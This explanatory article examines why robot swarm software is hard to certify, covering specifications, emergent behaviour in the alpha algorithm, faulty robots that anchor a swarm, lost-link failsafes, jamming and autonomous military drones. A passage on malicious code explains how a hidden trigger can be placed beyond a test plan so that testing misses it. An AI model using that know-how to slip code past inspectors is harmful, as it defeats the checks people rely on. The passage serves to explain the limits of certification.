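# Why robot swarm software is hard to certify as free of malfunction and hidden malicious code

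## What a robot swarm is and what certifying its software would mean

A robot swarm is a group of robots, such as aerial drones, boats or ground vehicles, that coordinate through local sensing and messages, without a person steering each one. Each robot follows a local rule that turns what it senses and the messages it receives into its next action, and the group's actions result from many robots reacting to one another. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* compares this with a flock of starlings, in which all the birds follow the same few simple rules and no central brain directs the movement.

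Robot swarms are attractive mostly because they could need few human operators. Cameron Nowzari, a swarm researcher at George Mason University in Virginia, wants one or two people to manage hundreds of robots, and says in the university's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) that one pilot per robot would defeat the purpose. Having so few operators makes the job harder for anyone who must vouch for the software. A pilot with a single drone can notice that it is misbehaving and take over, but someone in charge of three hundred cannot do that for each of them, so much more depends on the software being right in the first place.

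The Russian V2U attack drone shows how simple a local rule can be. The drones have wings of different colours, and each colour has a place in a queue of targets. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. According to The Straits Times, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern of the whole group that no single robot's program contains. The term covers useful patterns as well as unwanted ones.

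### Swarms and scripted fleets

People also use "swarm" for groups of drones that do not react to one another. *Drone Swarms*, a 2023 article from ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, criticized press reports for using the word to describe Russian mass launches against Ukraine, because the drones were not coordinating.

It is harder to say whether a drone light show is a swarm. In February 2026 a Chinese company flew 22,580 drones over the city of Hefei from a single computer, and only 25 failed to take off, as BGR's *China Shatters Another World Record With The Largest Drone Show Ever Performed* reports. In *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, counts light displays among the uses of swarm technology but notes that they run on preplanned motions. Vega and Nowzari (2025)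 write in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* that engineers tend to call any successful coordination a swarm, whereas biologists and psychologists insist that a light show is not one. Vega and Nowzari themselves suggest looking beyond the pattern in the sky to the process that generates it.

Classifying robot groups by the process that controls their movement is useful for certification, because that process determines what there is to check. In a scripted fleet, such as a drone light show, each robot follows a pre-programmed path without reacting to the others. An inspector can check for collisions before takeoff by comparing the planned positions of every pair of drones at every moment. For 22,580 drones, that means about 255 million pairs at each moment, which is a large but straightforward calculation. This check doesn't establish whether each drone will keep to its path in wind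 or with a failing motor.

A swarm has no such file. Nemyx, swarm software from the company Auterion, ran on at least 20 small quadcopters at a military exercise in Hawaii in November 2025, according to Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*. One operator marks the targets. The drones share their own positions and those of the targets in flight, and when one drone is lost, another switches to its target, according to Lenta.ru's *США получат рой умных дронов-камикадзе* (2026). The flight paths therefore depend on which drone is lost and when, so they can't be written out in advance. This makes the Hawaii swarm much harder to vouch for than the Hefei show, even though the show was more than a thousand times larger.

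GAO also describes an intermediate type of system, the centrally controlled group, in which a ground station or one lead drone directs the others during the flight. Much of what follows applies to these groups too, although their central program is an obvious place for an inspector to start.

### The software inside one drone

A swarm's software is a stack of programs, often from several suppliers. A typical drone has most of the layers below, though small drones may combine two of them on one chip, and many swarms don't use a learned model.

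| Layer | What it does | Same on every robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller | Reads the motion sensors many times a second and sets the motor speeds | Yes, if the airframes are alike; a winged drone and a quadcopter need different settings or different programs |
| Companion computer | Handles cameras, navigation and route planning, which need more computing power | Usually, within one model of drone |
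| Group coordination | Applies the local rules: who goes where, who takes which task | Yes, or at least compatible, since the robots must cooperate |
| Radio | Carries messages between robots, and between robots and operator | Same message format; separate addresses and often separate cryptographic keys |
| Learned model | Recognises objects or chooses actions, using patterns it acquired from training data | Usually an identical copy |
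| Ground station | Shows the operator the swarm and sends orders | Not on the robots; one station can serve them all |

In Auterion's system, each drone carries an onboard computer, Skynode, which runs the AuterionOS operating system, and Nemyx runs on top as an app. Any compatible drone can join a swarm through a software update, according to the company's press release, as relayed in Soha's *Một người Mỹ điều khiển 3 UAV tấn công cùng lúc*. The drones can be of different types. At a demonstration in Munich in December 2025, Nemyx coordinated eight short-range attack drones and two winged reconnaissance drones, with three manufacturers taking part, Rozouvan reports. A more recent system, SWARMR from the Finnish defence company Patria, has a similar design. Scout and strike drones fly together, and every airframe runs one operating system, NestOS, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's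 SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026). Patria showed the drones at a closed event in Finland, which Singsit (2026) reported on 3 December in *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*.

Running identical software on every drone makes inspection easier, because checking one drone's coordination code checks it for all of them. It also removes a protection that people tend to expect from having many drones. If twenty drones run the same program and all meet a condition that the programmer forgot, they can all fail in the same second, which would rarely happen if their programs were unrelated. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one shared cause brings down many machines at once.

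### One requirement, followed to a certificate

Almost anyone would want the following of a flying swarm: no two drones come closer than two metres. That sentence is a first attempt at a specification, an exact statement of what the system must always or never do. In symbols, for every pair of drones i and j and every moment t of the flight,

distance(pᵢ(t), pⱼ(t)) ≥ 2 m,

where pᵢ(t) is the position of drone i at time t.

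The two-metre rule does not specify whether the distance is measured between the drones' centres or their rotor tips, whether the flight includes the time they stand side by side on the launch pad, or whether it applies to their real positions or the ones they estimate. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by more than two metres, so drones could collide while the software keeps their estimated positions two metres apart. According to BGR, the Hefei show drones had positioning accurate to centimetres, so better equipment can reduce this error. Someone has to settle these points before any checking can start, because two inspectors who settle them differently will be checking different things.

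Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE, describes the main methods. Engineers can sometimes prove logically that the system itself has a required property. For many complex systems they cannot, so they prove the property for a simplified mathematical model or run many tests, in the real world or in simulation. Tests cannot cover every situation, because an autonomous machine meets too many. For the two-metre rule, a proof might show that the coordination program never orders two drones too close together, provided that position errors stay below half a metre and messages arrive within a tenth of a second. If either condition fails, the proof no longer applies. A simulation would fly the swarm many thousands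 of times and record the smallest gap, but its results would cover only those flights.

Validation, by contrast, means checking whether the system and its specification meet people's needs in the real setting. According to NASA's systems engineering handbook, engineers should keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?" Two metres may be too little separation, because a quadcopter's rotors push air downwards, which can upset another drone flying well over two metres below. The rule is also incomplete, since a search swarm could obey it while scattering so widely that it finds no missing hikers.

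Certification means that a responsible body formally accepts the evidence as sufficient for a stated use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an independent body's check that a system conforms to the regulations, and stresses that the assessment is legal rather than scientific. A certificate for the two-metre rule would therefore record that an aviation authority, for example, found the evidence good enough for up to fifty drones of one model, with one version of the software, over farmland, in winds below a stated speed. It would not assert that a collision is impossible.

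Certifying one version of the software is awkward in this industry because the software keeps changing. Patria and its partner NestAI promise that SWARMR will keep evolving after deployment, and Nexithon Technologies argues that the system's value depends on how quickly each change can be recertified. After every update, some of the old evidence may no longer hold. Fisher and colleagues describe a related difficulty. Certification today is often based on the assumptions that the possible hazards are finite, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change during the system's life. Those assumptions fail for a machine that learns or that operates where nobody can foresee every situation.

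Few developers of autonomous systems seem to go through certification. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 24 per cent of 41 respondents said their system had done so, and some of those named only an internal standard. The sample is small and covers autonomous systems in general, so the figure can't be taken as a rate for swarms.

### Malfunction and malicious code

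A buyer or regulator might want two promises about a swarm's software. The first is that it will not malfunction, meaning that it will not break its specification through human error or bad luck. The second is that it contains no malicious code, meaning instructions that someone deliberately added to make it act against its owner's interest. The second promise is not a stricter version of the first, and evidence for one can be nearly worthless for the other.

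Malfunction is behaviour that departs from a specification, whereas malice depends on who put an instruction there and whom it serves. According to Lenta.ru, Nemyx includes a mechanism that can deactivate the whole swarm at once in an emergency. In the owner's hands, that is a safety feature many regulators would welcome. If a supplier had secretly kept a key to it, the same mechanism would be a back door, even though the code that shuts down the drones could be identical. Conversely, a swarm running malicious code could fly to the wrong place without ever breaking the two-metre rule.

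The two also differ in how well testing can find them. Suppose an accidental fault occurs at random in one flight in a thousand. The chance that it never appears in n test flights is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for 3,000 flights and about 0.25 per cent for 6,000. Testing can therefore find such faults, slowly and at some expense, provided the test flights resemble the flights in service.

An adversary who hides a fault in the software normally chooses a trigger for it, the condition under which it starts to act. The trigger might be a date after the tests end, a region where nobody holds trials, or a particular radio message. If no test includes that condition, the tests will miss the hidden code whether there are 3,000 flights or three million. The calculation that justified testing no longer applies, because it relied on the fault appearing independently of what the testers were doing.

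The contrast is less clear in practice, because many honest programming errors also appear only in conditions that no test covers and can go unnoticed for years. But an adversary who knows the test plan, as an employee of the supplier might, can design malicious code to avoid detection by those tests. Fisher and colleagues point out that certification from records of past runs covers only the runs that somebody observed, a limit that applies to both kinds of fault. With accidental faults, one can at least argue that the unobserved runs are probably much like the observed ones, whereas an adversary tries to make them differ.

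Whether an arbitrary piece of software will ever carry out some forbidden action is an undecidable question, meaning that no single program can answer it correctly in every case. A perfect general-purpose scanner for such actions therefore cannot exist, but people and programs can still answer the question for many particular pieces of software.

Four obstacles make it hard to certify that a swarm's software is free of malfunction and hidden malicious code. First, an inspector can read only the code of a single robot but has to judge how the whole group will behave. Second, links fail, and the swarm may carry on without its human controller, so the software must work correctly when nobody can correct it. Nexithon Technologies says that SWARMR's drones keep coordinating if the connection to the ground drops. Third, someone may have hidden code in any layer of the stack, including layers that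 the swarm's maker bought from others. Fourth, every method of checking, from reading the code to flying the drones, has limits that an adversary can study as well as an inspector can.

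## How group behaviour arises from local rules and how one faulty robot can spoil it

The alpha algorithm uses radio to keep a group of moving robots together. It is short enough to follow by hand, which makes it a good example of how emergent behaviour arises. It belongs to a family of algorithms that Nembrini, Winfield and Melhuish presented in *Minimalist Coherent Swarming of Wireless Networked Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2002). Winfield, Liu and colleagues set out its rules in *Modelling a Wireless Connected Swarm of Mobile Robots* (2008).

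### The alpha algorithm step by step

Each robot has a short-range radio and some collision sensors, whose range is shorter still. It has no map and doesn't know its own position or anyone else's. Its program amounts to this:

1. Drive straight ahead, and regularly broadcast "I am here" with an identity number.
2. Every so often, count the robots whose messages arrive. These are the neighbours.
3. If the count has dropped below a set number, α, turn through 180 degrees and drive back.
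4. Once the count has recovered, turn in a random direction and carry on.
5. If the collision sensors detect something close, turn away from it and then resume.

Suppose α is 5, and a robot near the edge of the group is driving outwards with seven neighbours. It keeps going as the count falls to six and then five, but turns round at four. The others are most likely to be back the way it came, so it will usually have five neighbours again before long. The random turn then stops the swarm from collapsing, which could happen if every returning robot kept heading inwards. A robot also counts its neighbours less often than it checks for obstacles, because after a U-turn it needs time to get back into range before the next count is useful.

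Robots in the middle rarely run short of neighbours, so they wander freely, while those at the edge keep turning back. The swarm forms a loose cloud that changes shape but stays together, although nothing in the program refers to a cloud, an edge or a centre. The value of α sets the density, so a swarm with α at 10 is smaller and tighter than one with α at 5.

### Why correct robots can make an incorrect swarm

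Twelve robots, again with α at 5, might drift into two clumps of six. Every robot is in range of the five others in its clump, and a single radio link joins the two clumps. The two robots at the ends of that link have six neighbours each. If they drift apart, each still has five, so neither turns back. The swarm then splits in two, which Winfield and colleagues call a serious limitation of the algorithm. All twelve robots have followed their instructions, and an inspector who checked the code on each one would find nothing wrong with it.

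Raising α to 6 would help these twelve robots, because a separate clump in which every robot had six neighbours would need at least seven members, and twelve robots can't form two clumps of that size. But this works only when α is about half the size of the swarm. A swarm of 200 would need α near 100, and only so many robots can physically fit within radio range of one another.

The later version uses a better repair, a different local rule in which each robot's message also lists its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with another, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one, and turns back if that number is no more than a threshold, β, usually 2 or 3. The robots at the two ends of the single link have no neighbours in common, so both turn back when they lose contact. Nembrini and Winfield, in *Emergent Swarm Morphology Control of Wireless Networked Mobile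 Robots*, describe β as a kind of adhesion because changing it alone changes how much ground the swarm covers.

In the usual method, which Winfield (2015) sketches in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, designers choose local rules by hand, run the swarm and see whether the group does what they wanted. They do not calculate the rules from the desired group behaviour. Simulation can explore only a small part of the possible settings, so Winfield and colleagues built a mathematical model of the alpha algorithm, and other studies have applied model checking to the algorithm.

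Robots running the same code still differ because calibration, battery charge and wear affect how each one senses and moves. Hunt (2026) therefore argues in *Temperament Engineering* that a swarm can be at best "quasi-homogeneous". Reading the shared program won't reveal these differences.

### Swarm taxis and the robot that cannot move

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory extended these algorithms so that the swarm also travels towards a beacon, a behaviour called taxis. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield tested one version with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots designed for teaching. These robots detect one another by flashing infrared light instead of using radio. Each turns away from robots that come too close. If it hasn't had to do this for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre.

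Each robot's beacon sensor detects whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the light's direction. Robots at the front block the light for those behind. A robot in the light keeps slightly more distance from its neighbours than a robot in shadow, so the front of the swarm moves away from the rest, towards the beacon. The attraction to the centre then pulls the others along. A single robot cannot find the beacon this way, and in the experiments it took at least five.

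*Safety in Numbers*, an earlier study by Winfield and Nembrini (2005), considered six kinds of possible fault in a radio-linked version, each in one robot or a few.

| Fault | Effect on the rest of the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot stays put but keeps transmitting, and can hold back a moving swarm |
| Radio | The robot wanders off, and the others avoid it as a moving obstacle |
| Collision sensors | The others avoid the robot, though it may hit obstacles or the beacon |
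| Beacon sensor | Practically none |
| Control system | At worst, the same as dead motors |
| Everything at once | The robot becomes an obstacle, and the others drive round it |

Winfield and Nembrini checked each fault against five group behaviours, such as staying together and surrounding the beacon. Of the thirty combinations, fifteen had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. All six serious cases involved a robot that could not travel but still took part in the radio network.

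A robot that is stuck but still has power keeps broadcasting "I am here", and the others keep counting it as a neighbour. In this version, a robot in the beacon's light turns back whenever it loses any neighbour. If that neighbour is stuck, the robots that should be leading the swarm forward keep returning to it. A robot with no power sends nothing, so no other robot turns back for it. Complete power failure therefore harms the swarm least, even though it is the worst fault for the robot itself. The stuck robot's messages are true, and a robot that sent false ones on purpose might do more harm.

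The control-system row is open to some doubt. Winfield and Nembrini thought a serious control-system failure was unlikely because the software is so simple, and they treated such failures as random events affecting a few robots. They set aside design errors (mistakes in the program itself), which they acknowledged are much harder to analyse for a whole swarm. They also listed the lack of a common point of failure among the reasons to call swarms robust, which is fair for motors and batteries but not for shared software.

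Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled e-pucks and measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind, which they call the self-repair time. They did ten runs for each fault. The baseline is the time the swarm would need to pass a failed robot that didn't slow it at all.

| Fault among ten robots | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
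| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 s | Not given; the swarm reached the beacon in 6 of 10 runs |

One completely dead robot made too little difference from the baseline to detect in ten runs. One robot with dead motors more than doubled the time. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

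### How many robots can fail

Reliability engineers have a standard formula for systems with spare parts. A k-out-of-N system has N components and works as long as at least k of them do. If each robot works with probability r, and robots fail independently of one another, the probability that the swarm works is

P = Σ C(N, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Each term is the probability that exactly i robots work.

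Suppose a task needs eight working robots and the group has ten, each 95 per cent reliable. The chance that all ten work is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.87 per cent. The chance that exactly nine work is 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or 31.51 per cent, and for exactly eight it is 45 × 0.95⁸ × 0.05², or 7.46 per cent. The chance that at least eight work is therefore about 98.85 per cent, so the group is much more reliable than any single robot.

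If any single fault stops the group, k equals N and only the first term remains. The success rate then falls to about 60 per cent for ten robots and to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, for a hundred. But a swarm of a hundred that needs only eighty working robots fails less than once in a million attempts. The same robots can therefore form a swarm that almost always succeeds or one that almost always fails, depending on k, which appears nowhere in their software and which someone has to find by experiment.

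The formula also assumes that a failed robot merely stops contributing. Winfield and Nembrini tried a variant in which each robot either fails harmlessly, with probability d, or becomes an anchor, with probability h. One anchor ruins the mission, but if there are none, a single working robot can complete it. The swarm's reliability is then (1 − h)ᴺ − dᴺ. Adding robots protects against harmless failures but raises the chance of an anchor. With d at 10 per cent and h at 0.1 per cent, the best swarm size is between three and four. The formula gives a reliability of 99.6 per cent for three robots and about 90 per cent for a hundred. Winfield and Nembrini rightly caution readers about this result, since the variant assumes one working robot is enough, and one robot cannot perform their taxis alone.

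Bjerknes and Winfield's model of swarm size is closer to the experiments. As the number of robots, N, grows, the swarm's diameter increases in proportion to √N and its speed falls in proportion to 1/√N. The swarm has to travel half its diameter, on average, to leave a stuck robot behind. Dividing this distance by the speed gives a self-repair time proportional to N, and the 879 seconds for ten robots works out to 87.9 seconds per robot.

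For forty robots, that comes to 3,516 seconds, or nearly an hour. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed a mean time between failures of eight hours, which an earlier study had found for thirteen robots from three manufacturers. Each robot then has about an 88.5 per cent chance of lasting that long. They also assumed that the swarm keeps working as long as 90 per cent of its robots do, here 36 of 40. With these values, the k-out-of-N formula gives a reliability of about 0.5. For a swarm of twenty, it is about 0.9. If the robots average 24 hours between failures, a swarm of seventy can also reach 0.9.

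These figures are not forecasts for other swarms. The 90 per cent threshold comes from ten robots and may not hold for forty, and the model treats every failure as the anchoring kind, although many real failures would be milder. The underlying argument is more reliable. If failures become more frequent as the swarm grows, and each one takes longer to recover from, then at some size new failures must arrive faster than the swarm can recover from old ones.

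### When swarms are robust

Having many robots and no leader does not always make a swarm robust, though research papers often assume it does. Bjerknes and Winfield wrote their paper against that assumption, and one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't true in general. Winfield and Nembrini found the anchoring problem but still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, because the other robots carried on in most of the cases they examined.

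The harm a faulty robot does seems to depend on how much the robots rely on one another. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish team work, in which the result comes from robots interacting, from parallel work, which any robot could do alone and more robots only speed up. Simulations by O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, show the difference within a single task, in which wheeled robots fetch items in an arena ten metres square. In open space, with ten robots that knew their own positions, each healthy robot collected a median of 10 items in fifteen minutes. When the motors of six robots deteriorated, the four healthy ones still collected 11 each. This is the robustness that researchers promise, but the group's total fell by roughly half because the faulty robots collected only about one item each.

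O'Keeffe then put three narrow corridors between the base and the items, and had the robots work out their positions through a chain of other robots leading back to base. Ten healthy robots collected a median of 4 items each. When two of the ten had motor faults, the median for the other eight was zero. In a swarm of twenty, the median stayed at 5 even with four such faults, so a larger swarm helped here, unlike in the taxis experiments.

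Switching off an anchor stops it from holding the swarm back, but the dead robot still takes up space. In O'Keeffe's simulations, when faulty robots were shut down and replaced, the abandoned ones could block the corridors completely. Even in the open they tended to form clusters, because robots driving round an obstacle spend longer beside it and are more likely to fail there. Sending robots back to base before they failed worked as well as shutting them down, or better, in nearly every case.

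Anchoring doesn't depend on radio either. In *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) simulated swarms of 25 to 60 robots that watch one another with cameras, and healthy robots still clustered around stuck ones. The same percentage of stuck robots seemed to disrupt larger swarms more. The paper's remedy, modelled on locusts, has each robot pause now and then, look for neighbours that aren't moving, and avoid them afterwards.

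This caused a new problem, because two healthy robots that pause at the same moment each see the other standing still, classify it as faulty and avoid it. Enough of these mistakes broke the swarm into groups heading in different directions. Shefi and colleagues largely solved this by having each robot treat a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. With 8 of 40 robots stuck, the swarm then kept moving in good order, though the pauses made it slower when few robots were faulty. They chose the pause lengths by experiment and say they have no theory yet of how those lengths affect the result. This makes certification harder, because a safety measure inside each robot is another local rule whose effects on the group somebody has to check.

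Most of this research also concerns permanent faults. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) points out that methods for faults that come and go still need developing. A motor that cuts out for ten seconds and then recovers could easily pass a check made before or after the failure.

### Whether anyone can specify emergent behaviour

If the behaviour that matters belongs to the group, a specification has to describe the group, but researchers don't agree on what emergence is. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) gives a working definition that resembles the usual one, but also covers changes from one pattern to another and excludes anything a central controller prescribes. Because this definition depends partly on what is missing from the code, nobody could apply it just by watching the robots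 move.

Vega and Nowzari get round some of the difficulty by defining the group's motion through measurements alone. For six robots driving round in a circle, the average speed must be above zero, and the "circliness" must be zero, where circliness is

(r_max − r_min) / r_min,

and r_max and r_min are the distances of the farthest and nearest robots from the group's centre. Anyone with the tracking data can calculate both.

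The same data can't show whether the circling is emergent. The six robots might be parts of one rotating object, in which case nothing emerges. They might be a scripted fleet, which Vega and Nowzari class as nominal emergence. Or each robot might turn one way when it detects another ahead and the other way when it doesn't, which is weak emergence, the type Vega and Nowzari associate with swarms. The tracks could be identical in all three cases, so two observers who know different things about the robots can classify the same motion differently. Some researchers go further and tie emergence to the observer's surprise, which would make specifying an emergent behaviour in advance close to a contradiction.

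The dispute over the word probably matters less for certification than it may seem, because a specification can state what to measure without using the label. Winfield and colleagues already had a usable specification for the alpha algorithm. They call a swarm coherent if any break in its radio network lasts less than a set time, T. More exactly, for every moment t, the network must connect all the robots at some moment between t and t + T. This is a precise requirement on the whole group, though no single robot can measure whether the group meets it.

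For real robots, such requirements need a tolerance, because the robots will never score exactly zero for circliness. They also need a deadline, because in one of Vega and Nowzari's simulations robots that started at random took about 100 seconds to form the circle. Vega and Nowzari warn that systems which look alike under controlled conditions can respond very differently to a disturbance. A swarm that passes on a calm day may therefore be forming its circle by a process that fails in wind.

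Unwanted group behaviour is harder to specify, because a list of forbidden patterns can include only those somebody has thought of. Winfield and Nembrini noted that engineers have no formal method for finding hazards and have to brainstorm them. Their own analysis revealed the anchoring robot only because they considered how each fault in turn would affect the group.

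## What swarm software does when it loses its human controller

The robots in the taxis experiments had no human controller, but most swarms outside a laboratory do, usually connected by radio. Engineers call it a lost link when a robot can no longer exchange messages with that person. This is common enough that ordinary autopilot programs include instructions for it, but programmers mostly wrote those instructions for a single drone, and they can cause problems when hundreds of drones follow them at once.

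### How a link fails and how the software notices

In open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a drone ten kilometres away receives a hundredth of the power it would at one kilometre. Hills and buildings block the signal and can also reflect it. TacLink C2, a vendor of drone-control software, points out that reflected signals can arrive out of step with the direct one and cancel it. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source autopilot, lists more mundane causes of lost contact: an operator switches off the ground station, a radio loses power or a wire comes loose.

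Jamming is deliberate interference, in which someone transmits noise on the frequency the drone is using. If both transmitters have similar antennas in open air, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²,

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and the operator's radio, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. With equal powers, an operator ten kilometres away and a jammer one kilometre away, the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal. Radios that hop between frequencies can withstand some of this. But a swarm flying towards a jammer is usually flying away from its operator, so both distances change in the jammer's favour.

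The drone's software can detect that messages have stopped, but not which of these causes is responsible. A ground station regularly sends a short message called a heartbeat, and ArduPilot counts the seconds since the last one. After five seconds, by default, it treats the link as lost and starts a failsafe, a preset emergency response. ArduPilot has the same rule for ground robots and boats. The failsafe stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

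A long timeout leaves the drone following an order that nobody can correct. At 15 metres per second, it travels 75 metres in five seconds. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, in the manual for PX4, another open-source autopilot, tells users to keep the timeout for manual control short because the drone keeps following the pilot's last stick position until the time runs out. But if the timeout is too short, brief gaps in reception trigger unnecessary emergency responses.

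False alarms add up quickly in a swarm. Suppose the ground station sends one heartbeat a second, each drone misses one in five at random, and five misses in a row trigger a timeout. The chance that such a run begins in any given second is 0.8 × 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,900. Over a twenty-minute flight, each drone would have about 0.3 false alarms, and a swarm of 300 would have about 90. With a ten-second timeout, the whole swarm would have one false alarm in about 34 flights, but each drone would fly 150 metres before it reacted to a real loss of contact. In practice, misses come in bursts, for example when a drone passes behind a building, so the longer timeout helps less than it does in this rough calculation.

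PX4 makes the choice easier by dividing the wait into two stages. When the timeout ends, the drone normally holds its position for a set number of seconds before doing anything more drastic, so the operator has time to step in and the link has time to recover.

When the heartbeats resume, ArduPilot keeps the drone in its failsafe mode until the pilot switches it back. This is sensible for one drone, since otherwise it might change course every time a weak signal came and went. In a swarm, each drone counts its own missed heartbeats, so in a swarm of 300, a gap of about five seconds could leave 180 drones flying home and 120 still working, and one operator would have to manage both groups.

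### When hundreds of drones respond at once

The mildest response to losing the controller is to hold position, with a quadcopter hovering and a winged drone circling. This does little to restore contact inside a jammed area, because the drone stays where the signal can't reach it. Drones that took off together also run low on battery together, so a swarm that holds position can end up landing all at once.

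If the drones land, each comes down on whatever is below it, which may be a road, a crowd or a lake. A light show in Melbourne lost drones after contact with them failed. When a formation has several layers and every drone descends at the same speed, the drones stay apart in the air, but the upper ones land on those that have already landed.

Returning to the launch site is a common choice, but it may scale worst. Hundreds of drones with identical settings fly back at the same height, and their paths converge on the same small area. If the site can take one drone every ten seconds, the last of 300 lands after fifty minutes, which is longer than most small quadcopters can fly. Separate heights and landing spots help, but someone has to assign them before takeoff.

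A drone needs to know its position to fly home, and jamming often blocks satellite positioning as well as the control link. If both are lost, ArduPilot lands the drone instead. PX4 applies the more severe response whenever several failsafes trigger together. A jammer can therefore make a drone land on the spot instead of returning home, which an inspector who checked only the lost-link setting would not expect.

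Light-show software can bring a whole fleet home without collisions. Skybrush's *Plan collective RTH* explains that the show's designer computes return paths before the flight for a series of moments in the show, which can take a long time for a large fleet. According to Skybrush's *Collective RTH*, the system notifies every drone, then slows the show to a stop and sends the drones home along the computed paths. The notification needs a working link, so an operator who has lost contact with the fleet can't start this return, which is the safest way to bring the drones home.

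A partial loss may be worse than a total one, because some drones start a failsafe while their neighbours carry on. Show drones have no collision avoidance by default, according to Skybrush's *Security*. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (Park, Mok and Au, 2026) warns that a base station cannot reliably predict a failing drone's path, even during a controlled descent. In a dense formation, that drone can hit others and start a chain of collisions. The paper lists four light shows between 2018 and 2025 where many drones fell, and says that some such failures have been blamed on jamming while others remain unexplained.

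Park and colleagues propose moving the healthy drones out of the way of failing ones. They trained a neural network on simulated failures to estimate where each failing drone might go. If three failing drones each have a 10 per cent chance of passing through the same cube of air at a given moment, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The algorithm looks for paths that avoid such places. The results are preliminary, and the system only helps if the healthy drones' links still work, because it has to send them the new paths.

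Carrying on with the mission, which ArduPilot also allows, avoids the traffic problem because the drones keep doing what their neighbours expect. But their orders may be out of date. A rescue helicopter may have entered the area, or the operator may have been trying to cancel the mission when the link failed. Software that chooses a new plan can take account of what the drones' sensors detect, such as the helicopter. But hundreds of drones then need compatible plans, and whatever cut off the operator may also have cut some drones off from one another.

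### Why jamming pushes designers towards autonomy

In a war, the enemy can trigger any of these responses by jamming the operator's signal. If a swarm lands whenever it loses that signal, the enemy can ground it at will.

The war in Ukraine has made designers take the loss of contact with a human controller seriously. Both sides have flown attack drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, though hundreds of them would be hard to fly together. The coloured wings of the Russian V2U let one drone follow another by sight, which jamming can't block either. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv, Ukrainian forces already use onboard AI in cheap loitering munitions (attack drones that search an area before striking).

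The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tried to recreate such conditions in Alaska in June 2025, when five companies tested drones and radios against simulated jamming. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Several struggled at first to track targets and follow their routes, partly because of the jamming and partly because some of the technology was less mature than expected.

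More recent trials have tested software that needs less help from a person. L3Harris (2026), a US defence company, announced on 16 July that it had completed a flight test with Shield AI, which makes autonomy software called Hivemind. The companies say that several drones detected and analysed electronic threats, and that Hivemind, running on one aircraft, rerouted the drones behind it through a safe zone without human input. Their announcement doesn't include the number of aircraft or any measured results, or mention anyone cutting the link to the controllers. It is some evidence that software can reroute drones without a person, but not that it can do so reliably when a person can't be reached.

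A Swedish demonstration from January 2026, which drew press attention that September, went further in one respect, because the drone's software, from the Swedish company Scaleout, selected a target. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that after a person pressed the start button, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the possible targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person, so a person had set the area in advance and the software chose a target within it.

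A pilot stood by as a fail-safe during the Swedish flight, but could have intervened only over a working link. The flight therefore showed that the drone could manage without help, but not that it would behave acceptably when help was impossible.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) makes stronger claims about what seems to be a separate test, at −18 °C in Karlskoga. The company says a single drone pursued targets with no operator involved and located them to within one or two metres. When it lost sight of a target, the drone flew to the target's last known position and searched again. In a later test for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout deliberately cut the link to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer kept analysing data offline and sent its results when the connection returned, Tom's Hardware reports. None of these accounts describes a group of drones carrying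 on after someone cut the link to its controller, which is the test a certifier would most want to see.

### Why a divided swarm cannot stay in agreement

A jammer or a hill can also cut the links between robots, splitting the swarm into groups that cannot reach one another. Engineers call this a partition. Two results from computer science show that better programming can't fully solve the problems a partition causes.

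Suppose two groups of drones must either both turn back or both go on, because either group alone would fail, and any radio message may be lost. The northern group proposes turning back at noon, but it can't safely do so until it has confirmation that the southern group received the proposal. The southern group sends an acknowledgement, but then it needs confirmation that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

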